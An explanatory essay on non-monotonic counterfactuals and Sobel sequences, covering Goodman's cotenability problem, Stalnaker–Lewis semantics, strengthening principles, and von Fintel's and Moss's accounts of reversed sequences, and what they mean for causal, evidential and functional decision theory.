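# Non-monotonic counterfactuals in decision theory

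## What a Sobel sequence is and why it matters for choosing

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were the case. For example, "if I struck this match, it would light" is true of an ordinary dry match. But "if I struck this match and it were wet, it would light" is false of the same match. Philosophers call conditionals non-monotonic when adding a supposition can make a true one false, as it does here.

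This behaviour matters for decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. On several leading theories, an agent should compare what would happen if she took each of her options. If mentioning one more fact can reverse such a comparison, it might also reverse the advice, and there might be no right answer about what to do until someone settles how many facts to mention.

### Conditionals that reverse

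The "if" part of a counterfactual is its antecedent, and the "would" part is its consequent. A common notation, due to the philosopher David Lewis, is A □→ C, read as "if A were the case, C would be the case". The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show just the symptoms he is showing now, which can be an argument that Jones did take arsenic. In deliberation, one of the antecedents normally comes true, because the agent considers several acts and then performs one of them.

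Counterfactuals also differ from indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone.

The match example comes from Nelson Goodman, whose 1947 paper on counterfactuals started much of the modern discussion. Striking a match does not guarantee a flame unless other conditions hold, which the speaker leaves unsaid. Dohrn names a few in *Counterfactual Conditionals*: the match is dry and well made, and there is oxygen in the room. The wind, the friction of the striking surface and the laws of physics also matter, and the list has no end. The speaker also cannot keep every fact about the actual situation, because one of those facts is that the match did not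 light. Anyone who asserts the sentence about the match therefore relies on some facts and sets others aside. Adding "and it were wet" cancels one of the facts relied on, that the match is dry.

Logicians describe what goes wrong here as the failure of antecedent strengthening, the inference from A □→ C to (A ∧ F) □→ C, where F is some further fact and ∧ means "and". A conditional is non-monotonic if this inference is invalid for it, meaning that the inference sometimes leads from a truth to a falsehood. Many instances still lead from truth to truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if flipping a switch would turn on the light, then flipping the switch and painting it red would also turn on the light.

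In his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) Lewis made the failure more vivid by showing that the reversal can happen again and again. A course handout, also titled *Counterfactuals* (2025), sets out three of his examples, which run roughly as follows:

- **The lawn.** If I walked on the lawn, no harm would come of it; but if everyone walked on it, that would ruin the lawn.
- **Disarmament.** If the United States disarmed, there would be war; but if all the nuclear powers disarmed, there would be peace; but if they all did so without precautions against pollution, there would be war.
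- **The party.** If Otto had come, the party would have been lively; but if Otto and Anna had both come, it would have been dreary; but if Waldo had come as well, it would have been lively.

A Sobel sequence is a series of counterfactuals like this one, in which the antecedents get stronger, the consequents alternate, and all of the sentences seem true together. In symbols, the party example is A □→ C, then (A ∧ F) □→ ¬C, where ¬ means "not", and then (A ∧ F ∧ G) □→ C. In principle, the sequence can continue forever.

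### Where the sequences come from

Jordan Howard Sobel (1929–2010), who taught for most of his career in Toronto, came to these sentences from ethics. His 1961 dissertation, *What If Everyone Did That?*, was on generalization arguments, which criticise an act by pointing to what would happen if everybody did the same (Rabinowicz 2010, *In memoriam*). The lawn example has this structure. One walker does no damage, but if we add to the antecedent that everyone else walks there too, the grass dies. Utilitarians judge acts by how good their consequences are, so they have to know whether the relevant consequences are those of my walking on the grass or those of our all doing it. Sobel discussed utilitarianism at length in a 1970 article in *Inquiry*.

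In his 1973 book, Lewis credited Sobel with calling his attention to such sequences, and later writers named them after Sobel. The observation that a longer antecedent can change a counterfactual's truth value goes back further, to Goodman. Lewis's own examples keep Sobel's moral subject matter. In a paper from 1973, reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis imagines neglecting his duty. If he alone had done so, no harm would have followed. If a second person had also neglected his duty, harm would have followed, but a third person who did far more than his duty would have prevented it.

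Lewis used the sequences for a purpose unrelated to ethics, to argue against the view that a counterfactual is a strict conditional, or claim of necessity. On that view, A □→ C is true when C holds in every possible world, within some fixed range, in which A holds. (A possible world is a complete way things might have been.) If the party is lively in every world in the range where Otto comes, it must also be lively in any of those worlds where Anna comes too. But according to the second sentence of the sequence, the party would be dreary if both came. Both sentences can be true only if the range contains no world where both come. The second sentence is then true only because no world in the range could make it false, and so is any other claim about what would have happened if both had come, such as that the cow would have jumped over the moon.

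Lewis concluded that no single fixed range of worlds works for every counterfactual. He proposed that the range varies with the antecedent and extends only far enough to include some worlds where the antecedent is true. If I suppose that I let go of my pen, I should ignore worlds where gravity works differently, but I cannot ignore them if I suppose that the planets moved in spirals. On this proposal, Anna stays at home in the worlds most like ours where Otto comes to the party. Worlds where both come are less like ours, and the party is different there. Other philosophers keep the strict conditional and attribute the reversal to a change of context between the sentences. They are encouraged by the fact that the shorter sentence sounds doubtful after the longer one, as Schwarz describes in *Reversible Sobel Sequences*.

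### How decision theories use conditionals

The link between conditionals and choice is close to common sense. As R. A. Briggs puts the idea, someone making a decision should look for an act such that a good outcome would be likely if they performed it. Decision theorists make this precise with notions such as outcome and credence. An outcome is a way things might turn out, described fully enough to settle how good it is in the agent's view. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A host who thinks her party is slightly more likely than not to be lively has a credence of perhaps 0.6 that it will be.

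The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks that outcome is. On the standard view, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists disagree about which likelihoods to use as weights.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good the agent should expect things to be, using her credences conditional on her performing it. An act can therefore score well because it is a sign of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to produce one.

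Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in the 1970s using counterfactuals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors would prefer to call it "counterfactual decision theory". Its contrast with EDT resembles the contrast between the two sentences about Oswald, one of which concerns what is so given that something happened and the other what would have been so if it had happened.

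In functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, the agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure produced a particular output wherever anything runs that procedure or predicts its result. Suppose a skilled predictor has already worked out how she decides and predicted her choice. In CDT she treats that prediction as fixed whichever act she considers, whereas in FDT she supposes it would have been different if her procedure gave a different output.

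Sobel and Lewis were both causal decision theorists. Rabinowicz groups Sobel's version of the theory with those of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Brian Skyrms, and *What Would Lewis Do?* describes Lewis's account of rational action as "a fairly standard causal decision theory". So the two philosophers most closely associated with Sobel sequences both thought that a theory of choice could use conditionals of this general kind. They may have been wrong, but it would be odd if they had failed to notice a conflict.

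### The worry as an argument

Imagine that the host of the party is deciding whether to invite Otto, who will come if she asks him and not otherwise. She wants a lively evening. "If I invited Otto, the party would be lively" speaks in favour of the invitation. "If I invited Otto and Anna came, the party would be dreary" speaks against it. Both sentences seem true, and both are about inviting Otto. The general form of the difficulty is this:

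1. On causal and functional decision theory, an agent ranks her acts by what would happen if she performed them (or, for FDT, if her decision procedure selected them).
2. Conditionals about what would happen can reverse when someone adds facts to the antecedent.
3. Any act admits of a description that includes more facts.
4. So what these theories recommend depends on how much the agent puts into the description.

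A theory of rational choice should not give opposite advice to two agents with the same beliefs and desires just because one described her options in more detail. But this could happen if the conclusion is right and nothing determines how much detail to include.

The first premise is an accurate summary, but it leaves open which conditionals the theories use. An agent is rarely certain what would happen, so she weighs many outcomes instead of relying on the truth of a single conditional. An added fact matters to her only if it changes the weights. The conditional may also be narrower than the everyday one. Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that Sobel defined expected utility with his own conditional. It is true when either the consequent already holds and would still hold if the agent acted, or it does not hold but the act would cause it. Anyone making the argument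 has to show that reversals still occur with the conditional the theory uses.

EDT is not in the first premise because it does not use counterfactuals, but it can still face the same kind of reversal. The host may be confident that the party will be lively given that Otto comes, and confident that it will be dreary given that Otto and Anna both come. If sensitivity to added facts were enough to discredit a theory, it would discredit EDT too.

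The Sobel sequences support the second premise, but theorists who explain them by a change of context would dispute it. Even if the premise is true, it is a very limited claim. The red switch still turns on the light, so the argument needs an account of which additions reverse a conditional and which do not. Even when a conditional does reverse, the choice may stay the same. If Anna's presence would make the evening equally dreary with or without Otto, adding her to both descriptions gives the host no reason to prefer either option.

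The third premise is plainly true of sentences, since any sentence can be extended with "and", but it is less clearly true of options. If the host has no control over whether Anna comes, she can choose to invite Otto but cannot choose to invite Otto while Anna comes. Facts about what the agent herself will do later are harder to classify. Sobel wrote about one such dispute, over whether a person's predictable future failures should count in judging what she ought to do now.

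The step from the premises to the conclusion also needs scrutiny. Two sentences with different antecedents can differ in truth value without the theory giving conflicting advice. The argument needs the further assumption that nothing in the theory fixes which antecedent the agent should use. One reply is that she should suppose only the act and let the conditional settle whether Anna would be there. A rival reply is that she should also hold on to everything she knows. The two replies give different results if the host knows that Anna is on her way but would turn back on hearing that Otto was coming.

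## Which facts can safely be added to an antecedent

### Goodman's problem of cotenability

Goodman asked which background facts a speaker may rely on when she asserts that a match would light if she struck it. A bad choice can support the wrong conclusion. If she keeps the facts that there is oxygen, that the match is well made, and that it does not light, and then supposes that she strikes it, she can infer that it must be wet, since a dry match would have lit. By this reasoning, "if I struck the match, it would be wet" is as well supported as "if I struck the match, it would light".

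According to Goodman, we may add only facts that are cotenable with the antecedent. A fact F is cotenable with A if it is false that F would be false if A were true, or in symbols ¬(A □→ ¬F). The dryness of a match is cotenable with striking it, because striking a match does not make it wet. Its failure to light is not cotenable with striking it, because the match would light if struck. Anna's arrival at the party is not cotenable with Otto's coming if she would turn back on hearing that he was coming.

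The definition of cotenability contains a counterfactual. To know whether the match would light if she struck it, the speaker has to know which facts are cotenable with striking it, and to know that, she has to know what would be true if she struck it. Goodman recognized this circularity and did not claim to have a solution.

### Choosing the closest world

Stalnaker and Lewis avoided the circle by comparing whole possible worlds instead of sorting facts one by one. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) began with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, he proposed that they add the antecedent hypothetically to their beliefs, adjust those beliefs as needed for consistency, and see whether the consequent is true. To explain what makes a conditional true, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world where the antecedent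 is true but that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world.

A selection function, written f(A, w), picks out that world for each antecedent A and each starting world w. The counterfactual A □→ C is true at w if C is true at f(A, w). Stalnaker placed four conditions on the function:

- A is true in the world that the function selects for A.
- The function selects an "absurd" world, where everything is true, only if A is impossible.
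- If A is already true at w, the function selects w itself.
- If A is true in the world selected for B, and B is true in the world selected for A, then these are the same world.

The last condition prevents one world from being closer than another for one antecedent but further away for a different antecedent. Together with the third condition, it puts all the selected worlds in a single order that starts with w.

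*Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) describes Lewis's picture of worlds arranged in nested spheres. The actual world is alone at the centre, and larger spheres include worlds that are less and less like it. On Lewis's account, A □→ C is true if some world where A and C are both true is closer to the centre than any world where A is true and C is false. It is also vacuously true if A is true in none of the worlds. Unlike Stalnaker, Lewis let several worlds tie for closest. He also denied that there is always a closest world where A is true. For example, for any world where a one-inch line is longer than an inch, there seems to be a closer one where the line is slightly shorter but still longer than an inch. Stalnaker replied that such tiny differences do not normally count towards similarity. Below, we follow Stalnaker in assuming that if A is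 possible, there is at least one closest world where A is true.

Both accounts still depend heavily on what makes one world closer than another. Stalnaker acknowledged that his formal conditions do not determine a unique selection function and that the rest depends on context. Goodman's question about which facts to keep has therefore become a question about which similarities matter. But the ordering allows precise answers about which additions to an antecedent are safe, whatever the details of similarity.

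Three worlds are enough to show that antecedent strengthening fails:

| World | Match struck? | Match dry? | Match lit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ (actual) | No | Yes | No |
| w₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w₂ | Yes | No | No |

Suppose w₁ is closer to w₀ than w₂ is, because w₂ differs from w₀ in the dryness of the match as well as in the striking. The closest world where someone strikes the match is then w₁, so "if I struck the match, it would light" is true. The closest world where someone strikes it and it is wet is w₂, so "if I struck the match and it were wet, it would light" is false. Both sentences use the same ordering, but the longer antecedent excludes w₁, which leaves w₂ as the closest world.

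### Facts that would hold anyway

Adding "and it were dry" to the antecedent, by contrast, changes nothing, because w₁ is still the closest world where the antecedent is true. This is an instance of cautious monotonicity, the principle that one can infer (A ∧ F) □→ C from A □→ F and A □→ C. If F would be true were A true, adding F to the antecedent preserves every consequence.

The proof is short with Stalnaker's selection function. Suppose A □→ F is true at w. Then both A and F are true in the world selected for A, and A is true in the world selected for A ∧ F. By the fourth condition, the two selected worlds are the same. So if C is true in the world selected for A, it is true in the world selected for A ∧ F.

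The proof also works if several worlds tie for closest. Suppose F is true in all the closest A-worlds (the worlds where A is true). Each of these is then an (A ∧ F)-world, and no (A ∧ F)-world can be closer, since it would also be a closer A-world. So all the closest A-worlds are among the closest (A ∧ F)-worlds. There are no others, because if an (A ∧ F)-world v is not among the closest A-worlds, some closest A-world is closer than v, and F is true in that world too. The two sets are therefore the same, so the same statements are true throughout both.

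Because the sets are identical, adding F creates no new consequences either. If C would be true given A ∧ F, and F would be true given A, then C would be true given A alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls this converse of cautious monotonicity "Limited Transitivity" and cautious monotonicity itself "Limited Antecedent Strengthening".

In the party example, Anna would stay at home if Otto came, so the host can add Anna's absence to "if I invited Otto" without affecting the result. But if Anna would come in Otto's absence, adding "and Anna stayed at home" to "if I did not invite Otto" means considering a more distant possible world, where the evening may go quite differently. When comparing two acts, the host can safely add a fact to both antecedents only if it would hold whichever act she performed.

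Some experimental evidence suggests that cautious monotonicity does not describe how people talk. McHugh and Klochowicz, whose work the encyclopedia reports, asked people to imagine a light with two switches, A and B, each of which can be up, neutral or down. The light is on only when A is neutral and B is either up or neutral. Now A is neutral and B is down, so the light is off. "If switch B were not down, neither switch would be down" seems true, since A would stay where it is. "If switch B were not down, the light would be on" seems true for the same reason. By cautious monotonicity, the light would also be on if B were not down and neither switch were down. That antecedent is logically equivalent to "neither switch were down". But people found "if neither switch were down, the light would be on" much less acceptable than "if switch B were not down, the light would be on".

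A likely explanation is that the words "neither switch" draw attention to the position of A, which might then be up. One could respond to the result by giving up cautious monotonicity, or by denying that logically equivalent antecedents can always replace each other. Other experiments, with a light and two ordinary switches, already suggest that people do not treat equivalent antecedents alike. The result is therefore a reason to word antecedents carefully, but it does not by itself refute cautious monotonicity.

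### Facts that might hold

Cautious monotonicity does not apply to a fact that might or might not hold if the agent acted. A stronger principle covers such facts: from A □→ C and ¬(A □→ ¬F), infer (A ∧ F) □→ C. Boylan and Schultheis call it Strengthening with a Possibility in *How Strong is a Counterfactual?* Its second premise is Goodman's condition of cotenability, so the principle would let a speaker add any fact that is cotenable with the antecedent. If A is possible, any fact that would hold given A is cotenable with A, so the principle implies cautious monotonicity.

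In one example, a student claims that she would have passed modal logic if she had taken it. Someone points out that Joe, a notoriously harsh grader, might have taught it. If that is right, it seems she must either insist that she would have passed even Joe's course or withdraw her claim. If Joe was on leave and could not have taught the course, she can stand by her claim even though she would have failed with him.

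Boylan and Schultheis nevertheless argue that the principle is invalid. In their counterexample, Alice, Billy and Carol each throw a die. Anyone who throws an odd number wins $10, and anyone who throws an even number loses $10. No throw has any effect on the others. Alice throws odd, Billy throws even and Carol throws odd. Now consider three claims:

- If Alice and Billy had thrown the same type of number, at least one person would still have won $10.
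- If Alice and Billy had thrown the same type of number, all three might have thrown the same type.
- If all three had thrown the same type of number, at least one person would still have won $10.

The claim about Alice and Billy's effect on the winnings seems true because Carol would still have thrown an odd number. The "might" claim seems true because Billy might have thrown odd, as Alice and Carol did. But if all three had thrown the same type, they might all have thrown even, and then nobody would have won. So the last claim seems false, although it follows from the others by Strengthening with a Possibility. Boylan and Schultheis give a similar case without dice, in which three people who do not know each other choose between two parties.

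Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts cannot make all three judgments true. We can write each world as three letters, for the throws of Alice, Billy and Carol in that order, so that the actual world is OEO. If someone would have been sure to win had Alice and Billy matched, then EEE is not among the closest worlds where they match. If all three might have matched in that case, then OOO is among those closest worlds. Stalnaker and Lewis both assume that, of any two worlds, either one is closer or they are tied, so OOO must be closer than EEE. But then, if all three had matched, they would all have thrown odd and won, which contradicts the third judgment.

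Boylan and Schultheis therefore drop the assumption that all worlds are comparable. They borrow the linguist Angelika Kratzer's notion of an ordering source, a list of the facts that matter for similarity in a given conversation. Here the listed facts are that Alice throws odd, Billy throws even and Carol throws odd. One world is at least as close as another if it preserves every listed fact that the other preserves. It is strictly closer if it also preserves at least one listed fact that the other does not.

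| World | Listed facts preserved | Does anyone win? |
|---|---|---|
| EEO | Billy even, Carol odd | Yes |
| OOO | Alice odd, Carol odd | Yes |
| OOE | Alice odd | Yes |
| EEE | Billy even | No |

EEO preserves everything that EEE does and more, so it is closer. OOO is closer than OOE for the same reason. But OOO and EEE have no preserved facts in common, so neither is closer, and they are not tied. The closest worlds where Alice and Billy match are EEO and OOO. Someone wins in both, and all three match in OOO. The closest worlds where all three match are OOO and EEE, and nobody wins in EEE. This gives all three judgments that Boylan and Schultheis want.

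This ordering lacks a feature called almost-connectedness. An ordering is almost-connected if, whenever one world is closer than another, any third world is either further away than the closer one or closer than the more distant one. EEO is closer than EEE, but OOO is neither further away than EEO nor closer than EEE. Boylan and Schultheis prove that, where closeness is a partial order, Strengthening with a Possibility is valid exactly when the ordering is almost-connected, a result they trace to Frank Veltman. They note in *Strengthening Principles and Counterfactual Semantics* that the total orderings of Stalnaker and Lewis rule out such a failure.

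Those who reject the principle still have to explain why it seems right in the case of Joe. They answer that it fails only if the speakers distinguish at least two ways for the longer antecedent to be true. In the game, all three players can match by throwing odd or by throwing even. But if the only questions at issue are whether the student took the course and whether Joe taught it, there is just one way for her to take the course with Joe, so the principle holds.

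Berntson (2021), in *The Paradox of Counterfactual Tolerance*, objects to the dice example, using a version with three coins to argue that no plausible standard of closeness supports all three judgments at once. If worlds are further away the more coins land differently, then a world where all three coins match because only Billy's changed is closer than one where both Alice's and Carol's changed, so the last claim is true after all. If the standard is loose enough to ignore one extra changed coin, the last claim is false, but so is the claim that Carol's coin would have landed as it did. Boylan and Schultheis have a single ordering that gives the verdicts they want, so the disagreement is over whether that ordering is a reasonable measure of closeness.

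In criticizing the philosopher John Pollock, Berntson raises another objection to orderings that leave worlds incomparable. Suppose Ophelia would have been pleased if it had rained or snowed. Then surely either she would have been pleased if it had rained, or she would have been pleased if it had snowed. This inference is invalid if worlds can be incomparable. The objection also applies to Boylan and Schultheis's ordering.

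However, Berntson also rejects Strengthening with a Possibility, for a different reason. Suppose that Socrates was five feet tall, and that he would not have reached ten feet if he had been at least six feet tall. Suppose also that, for any height from six feet up to ten, if he had been at least that tall, he might have been slightly taller. By Strengthening with a Possibility, he would still not have reached ten feet if he had been at least slightly taller than six feet. Repeating this step many times implies that he would not have reached ten feet if his height had been at least only slightly less than ten feet. This contradicts the assumption that he might then have been slightly taller.

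Berntson solves this by considering all the nearly closest worlds where the antecedent is true, those not much further away than some other such world. Small differences in distance do not matter, but they can add up. To explain why the principle usually seems to work, he proposes that one can add F to A if A ∧ F could have come about as easily as A ∧ ¬F. For example, a flipped coin could land heads as easily as tails, so if Margaux would have laughed had the coin been flipped, she would have laughed had it been flipped and landed heads.

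Cautious monotonicity holds under both proposals. The proof above does not assume that all worlds are comparable, and Berntson's version of the principle, "Strengthen Would", follows from rules he keeps. The disputed additions are therefore facts that might or might not hold if the agent acted.

### If there is always one closest world

On Stalnaker's account, Strengthening with a Possibility and cautious monotonicity have the same content when A is possible, because their extra premises are true in exactly the same cases. His function selects a single world for each possible antecedent, and C is either true or false in that world, so either A □→ C or A □→ ¬C is true (conditional excluded middle). If F is cotenable with A, then A □→ ¬F is false, so A □→ F is true by conditional excluded middle. Conversely, if A □→ F is true, then A □→ ¬F is false, because otherwise F and ¬F would both be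 true in the selected world.

Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle, using Quine's example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It seems wrong to assert that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, and equally wrong to assert that Verdi would have been French. Stalnaker responds that similarity is vague here. Each way of making it precise makes one of the two counterfactuals true, but nothing settles which one.

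A good argument for Stalnaker's view comes from probability. Suppose a fair coin is never flipped. Most people would say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if it had been flipped, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. The two conditionals cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100%. This is hard to explain if, as Lewis held, both are false. The argument also matters for decision theory, because an agent needs credences about what would happen, and it is simplest if they add up to one.

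Conditional excluded middle also affects how one should read the "might" claim about the dice. Boylan and Schultheis, like Lewis, treat "if A, it might be that F" as the denial of "if A, it would be that ¬F". Stalnaker cannot accept this in general, because it would make "might" and "would" equivalent whenever A is possible. He takes "might" to mean, roughly, that for all we know F would be true if A were. A defender of his view could then say that it is unsettled both whether Alice and Billy would have matched by throwing odd or even and what all three would have thrown. On this reading the "might" claim is acceptable and one should hesitate over the last claim, but the case does not refute the principle. Boylan and Schultheis reply that their judgments stay the same if they replace "might" with an explicit denial that the three would not have matched. Stalnaker's defender can answer that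 people often deny a sentence because it is unsettled rather than false.

### Two senses of "non-monotonic"

Logicians also use the word "non-monotonic" for a kind of inference. A consequence relation determines which conclusions follow from which premises. In classical logic this relation is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Everyday reasoning often lacks this property. Most people would conclude from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety can fly, but they would withdraw that conclusion if they learned that Tweety is a penguin. A consequence relation that models such default reasoning is non-monotonic.

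The counterfactuals of Stalnaker and Lewis are non-monotonic conditionals within a logic whose consequence relation is monotonic. From "I strike the match" and "if I struck the match, it would light", it follows that the match lights. This still follows if we add the premise that the match is wet, although the three premises cannot all be true if wet matches do not light when struck. But "if I struck the match, it would light" does not entail "if the match were wet and I struck it, it would light", because adding a condition to a counterfactual's antecedent can make the counterfactual false.

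Counterfactuals and default reasoning share a lot of structure, since one way to model default reasoning is to rank worlds by how normal they are and look at the most normal worlds where the premises are true. Both principles in this section therefore have counterparts in default reasoning. Strengthening with a Possibility corresponds to a rule called rational monotonicity, and Berntson notes that the counterfactual principle is also called by that name.

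| Principle | For counterfactuals | For default reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious monotonicity | From A □→ F and A □→ C, infer (A ∧ F) □→ C | If A supports F and A supports C, then A and F together support C |
| Rational monotonicity | From ¬(A □→ ¬F) and A □→ C, infer (A ∧ F) □→ C | If A does not support ¬F and A supports C, then A and F together support C |

The two senses are easy to confuse because both involve adding information. Someone who predicts that a match will light takes back her prediction when she learns that the match is wet. But she can believe from the start both that the match would light if she struck it and that it would not light if she struck it and it were wet, so she has nothing to take back in this case.

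## Whether the failure lies in the meaning or in a change of context

Sobel sequences refute antecedent strengthening only if all their sentences are true in the same context. Philosophers who doubt this point to what happens when a speaker reverses the order. The usual example concerns a parade in which the baseball player Pedro Martinez appears:

- If Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro.
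- But if Sophie had gone to the parade and ended up behind someone tall, she would not have seen Pedro.

In this order both sentences sound fine. If someone begins with the sentence about the tall person, however, it sounds wrong to continue, "But if Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro." A listener wants to ask about the tall person. The linguist Irene Heim first noticed the effect. It is a problem for Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, on which the order of the sentences doesn't affect whether they are true.

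### A strict conditional with a growing range

Kai von Fintel (2001) and Anthony Gillies (2007) used the reversed sequences to revive the strict conditional. They met Lewis's objection to a fixed range of worlds by letting the range grow as people talk. Sennet and Fisher (2025), in *Sobel-esque Sequences and Felicity Judgments in Philosophy of Language*, set out von Fintel's version, which calls the worlds under discussion the modal horizon. It works as follows:

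1. At the start of a conversation, the horizon contains only the actual world.
2. A counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent is true somewhere in the horizon. If it is not, the horizon expands to take in the closest worlds where the antecedent is true, and all worlds at least as close as those.
3. The counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in every world in the horizon where its antecedent is true.
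4. The horizon keeps its new size when the next sentence comes.

The first sentence about Sophie brings the closest worlds where she goes to the parade into the horizon. She sees Pedro in all of them, so the sentence is true. The second sentence adds more distant worlds where she stands behind someone tall, and it is also true. But if the speaker reverses the order, those distant worlds are already in the horizon when the speaker says that Sophie would have seen Pedro. Sophie goes to the parade in them and does not see him, so the sentence is now false.

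As with any strict conditional, antecedent strengthening is valid on this account as long as the range of worlds stays the same. The original sequence is no counterexample, because that range grew between the two sentences, though the facts about Sophie did not change. Von Fintel compares the case to the claim that France is hexagonal, which may be true in a casual conversation and false once people speak more precisely.

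Von Fintel also had a grammatical argument for strengthening. "Any" is acceptable in "I don't see any coins" but not in "I see any coins". On one theory, words like "any" can appear where a more specific term could replace a general one without making a true sentence false. If I don't see coins, I don't see gold coins. "Any" is also acceptable in "if I were to see any coins, I would take them", as this theory predicts if strengthening is valid. Sennet and Fisher reply that the theory allows too much. If John is the only person who ate a vegetable, and somebody ate kale, then John is the only person who ate kale. The theory therefore allows "John is unique in eating any vegetables", which is bad English.

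### What a speaker is entitled to assert

Sarah Moss (2012) kept Lewis's truth conditions and explained the reversed sequences with the rule that it is irresponsible to assert something that conflicts with a salient possibility one cannot rule out. The rule also applies to statements that aren't conditionals. In Sennet and Fisher's example, someone says that a ski lift has been closed a lot this week because of high winds, and then adds, "But we're going to have a good time skiing there today." This sounds bad because the first remark raises the possibility that the lift is closed today, and the speaker has done nothing to rule it out.

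In the same way, mentioning a tall person raises the possibility that Sophie might have been stuck behind one. On Lewis's account, if she might have been, it is false that she would have seen Pedro. A speaker who cannot rule out that possibility should not say that she would have seen him, even though the claim may well be true.

Moss's account has gaps, as Sennet and Fisher admit. It does not explain how a conditional about a tall person makes it salient that Sophie might have met one. It also depends on what the speaker knows, but readers notice the problem in a printed example that nobody is asserting, so they must be imagining a speaker who knows rather little.

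A further objection, from Karen Lewis, is that when someone brings up the tall person, the original speaker can naturally concede, "I guess she might not have seen Pedro." On David Lewis's account, this concession contradicts the original claim. If that claim is still true, as Moss allows, the concession is false. Sennet and Fisher answer that "might" here means only that, for all the speaker knows, Sophie would not have seen him. Karen Lewis instead lets relevance to the conversation affect which worlds count as closest. On her view, raising a relevant possibility can make the shorter sentence false, but merely mentioning one is not enough.

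### Cases that tell against the growing horizon

Some reversed sequences sound fine. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is walking north at ten in the morning with the Sun to his right. If he had turned right, he would have turned towards the Sun. If he had been walking south and had turned right, he would not have. Both claims seem true in either order. On von Fintel's account, the second claim expands the horizon to include worlds where the man walks south, so the first should be false when it comes after the second.

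Moss has an example where the reversal conveys information. A friend of Mary's has promised not to reveal whether she would have accepted a proposal from John. The friend says that John would have been very happy if he had proposed and Mary had said yes, and then that he would have been very unhappy if he had proposed. The listener concludes that Mary would have refused. Sennet and Fisher grant that von Fintel can explain this. The second remark is false at first, and the listener makes it true by removing from the horizon the worlds where Mary accepts. But if listeners can shrink the horizon, von Fintel needs to explain why they do not also shrink it to make the claim about Sophie true.

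According to Krassnig (2022), reversed sequences tend to sound better if the speaker stresses a contrasting word in the shorter antecedent, or if listeners can easily dismiss the added possibility. They tend to sound worse if the original antecedent and the added fact are causally linked. The examples above fit this last point, since going to a parade makes one likelier to end up behind someone tall, but turning right does not make it likelier that one was walking south.

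Sennet and Fisher add three kinds of case:

- **The horizon does not grow, but the sequence still sounds odd.** Suppose Pedro was in two parades, and Sophie could have left work for only one of them. Heidi says that if Sophie had gone to the morning parade and been behind someone tall, she would not have seen Pedro. Lana replies that if Sophie had gone to the afternoon parade, she would have seen him. Lana's reply sounds wrong, although Heidi's remark required no worlds where someone blocks Sophie's view in the afternoon.
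- **The account licenses a bad inference.** Sennet and Fisher nearly met for a beer at a brewery, while their funny friend Tim was in India. If they had met and Tim had joined them, they would have laughed. On von Fintel's account, this brings a world where Tim joins them into the horizon, so it follows that if they had met, Tim might have joined them. But he could not have, because he was in India.
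- **The sentence is odd but true.** Suppose Sophie did go to the parade and did see Pedro, but Heidi and Lana do not know this. Heidi mentions the tall person, and Lana says that if Sophie had gone, she would have seen Pedro. Her remark is out of place, but a witness could confirm that she was right.

The last case is the most damaging, because it distinguishes oddity from falsehood. On Stalnaker's account, if the antecedent is already true, the selected world is the actual one, so Lana's conditional is true. On von Fintel's account it is false, because the horizon also contains worlds where Sophie's view is blocked. The first case is weaker. A defender could say that a blocked view in the afternoon is no more remote than one in the morning, so both kinds of world enter the horizon together. Sennet and Fisher reply that the oddity would remain if the afternoon parade were much more remote.

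They judge the case for von Fintel's semantics "pretty weak" and the case against it "pretty strong". They base this on invented dialogues and their own sense of how these sound. They also find it strange that philosophers cannot simply tell whether the second sentence of a reversed sequence is false or merely inappropriate. But they are right that the reversal does not show that strengthening is valid. *Presuppositional Anaphora Is The Sobel Truth* likewise concludes that reversed sequences are compatible with many theories of conditionals, including a simplified version of Stalnaker's and Lewis's.

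### Reasonable inferences

If strengthening is invalid, we still need to explain why it often seems like good reasoning. Schultheis uses Stalnaker's notion of a reasonable inference in *Reasonable Inferences for Counterfactuals*. Roughly, an inference is reasonable if, whenever it is appropriate to assert the premises, nobody can come to know them without also coming to know the conclusion. An inference can meet this standard even if its premises are sometimes true when its conclusion is false.

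The argument is easiest to see with indicative conditionals. Suppose a guest who missed last night's party knows that if Otto came, it was lively. She then knows that either Otto stayed away or the party was lively. It follows that either Otto and Anna did not both come, or the party was lively. Someone who knows that one of two things is true normally knows that if the first is false, the second is true. For example, someone who knows that either the butler or the gardener did it normally knows that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. So the guest knows that if Otto and Anna both came, the party was lively.

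If the guest is certain that Otto and Anna together always make a party dreary, she can know "If Otto came, the party was lively" only by ruling out that both came. "If Otto and Anna both came, the party was lively" is then trivially true, though it may seem to conflict with the claim that Anna's presence would have spoiled the party. It sounds wrong because it presupposes that both may have come, which she has ruled out. Schultheis argues that similar principles make strengthening the antecedent reasonable for counterfactuals too.

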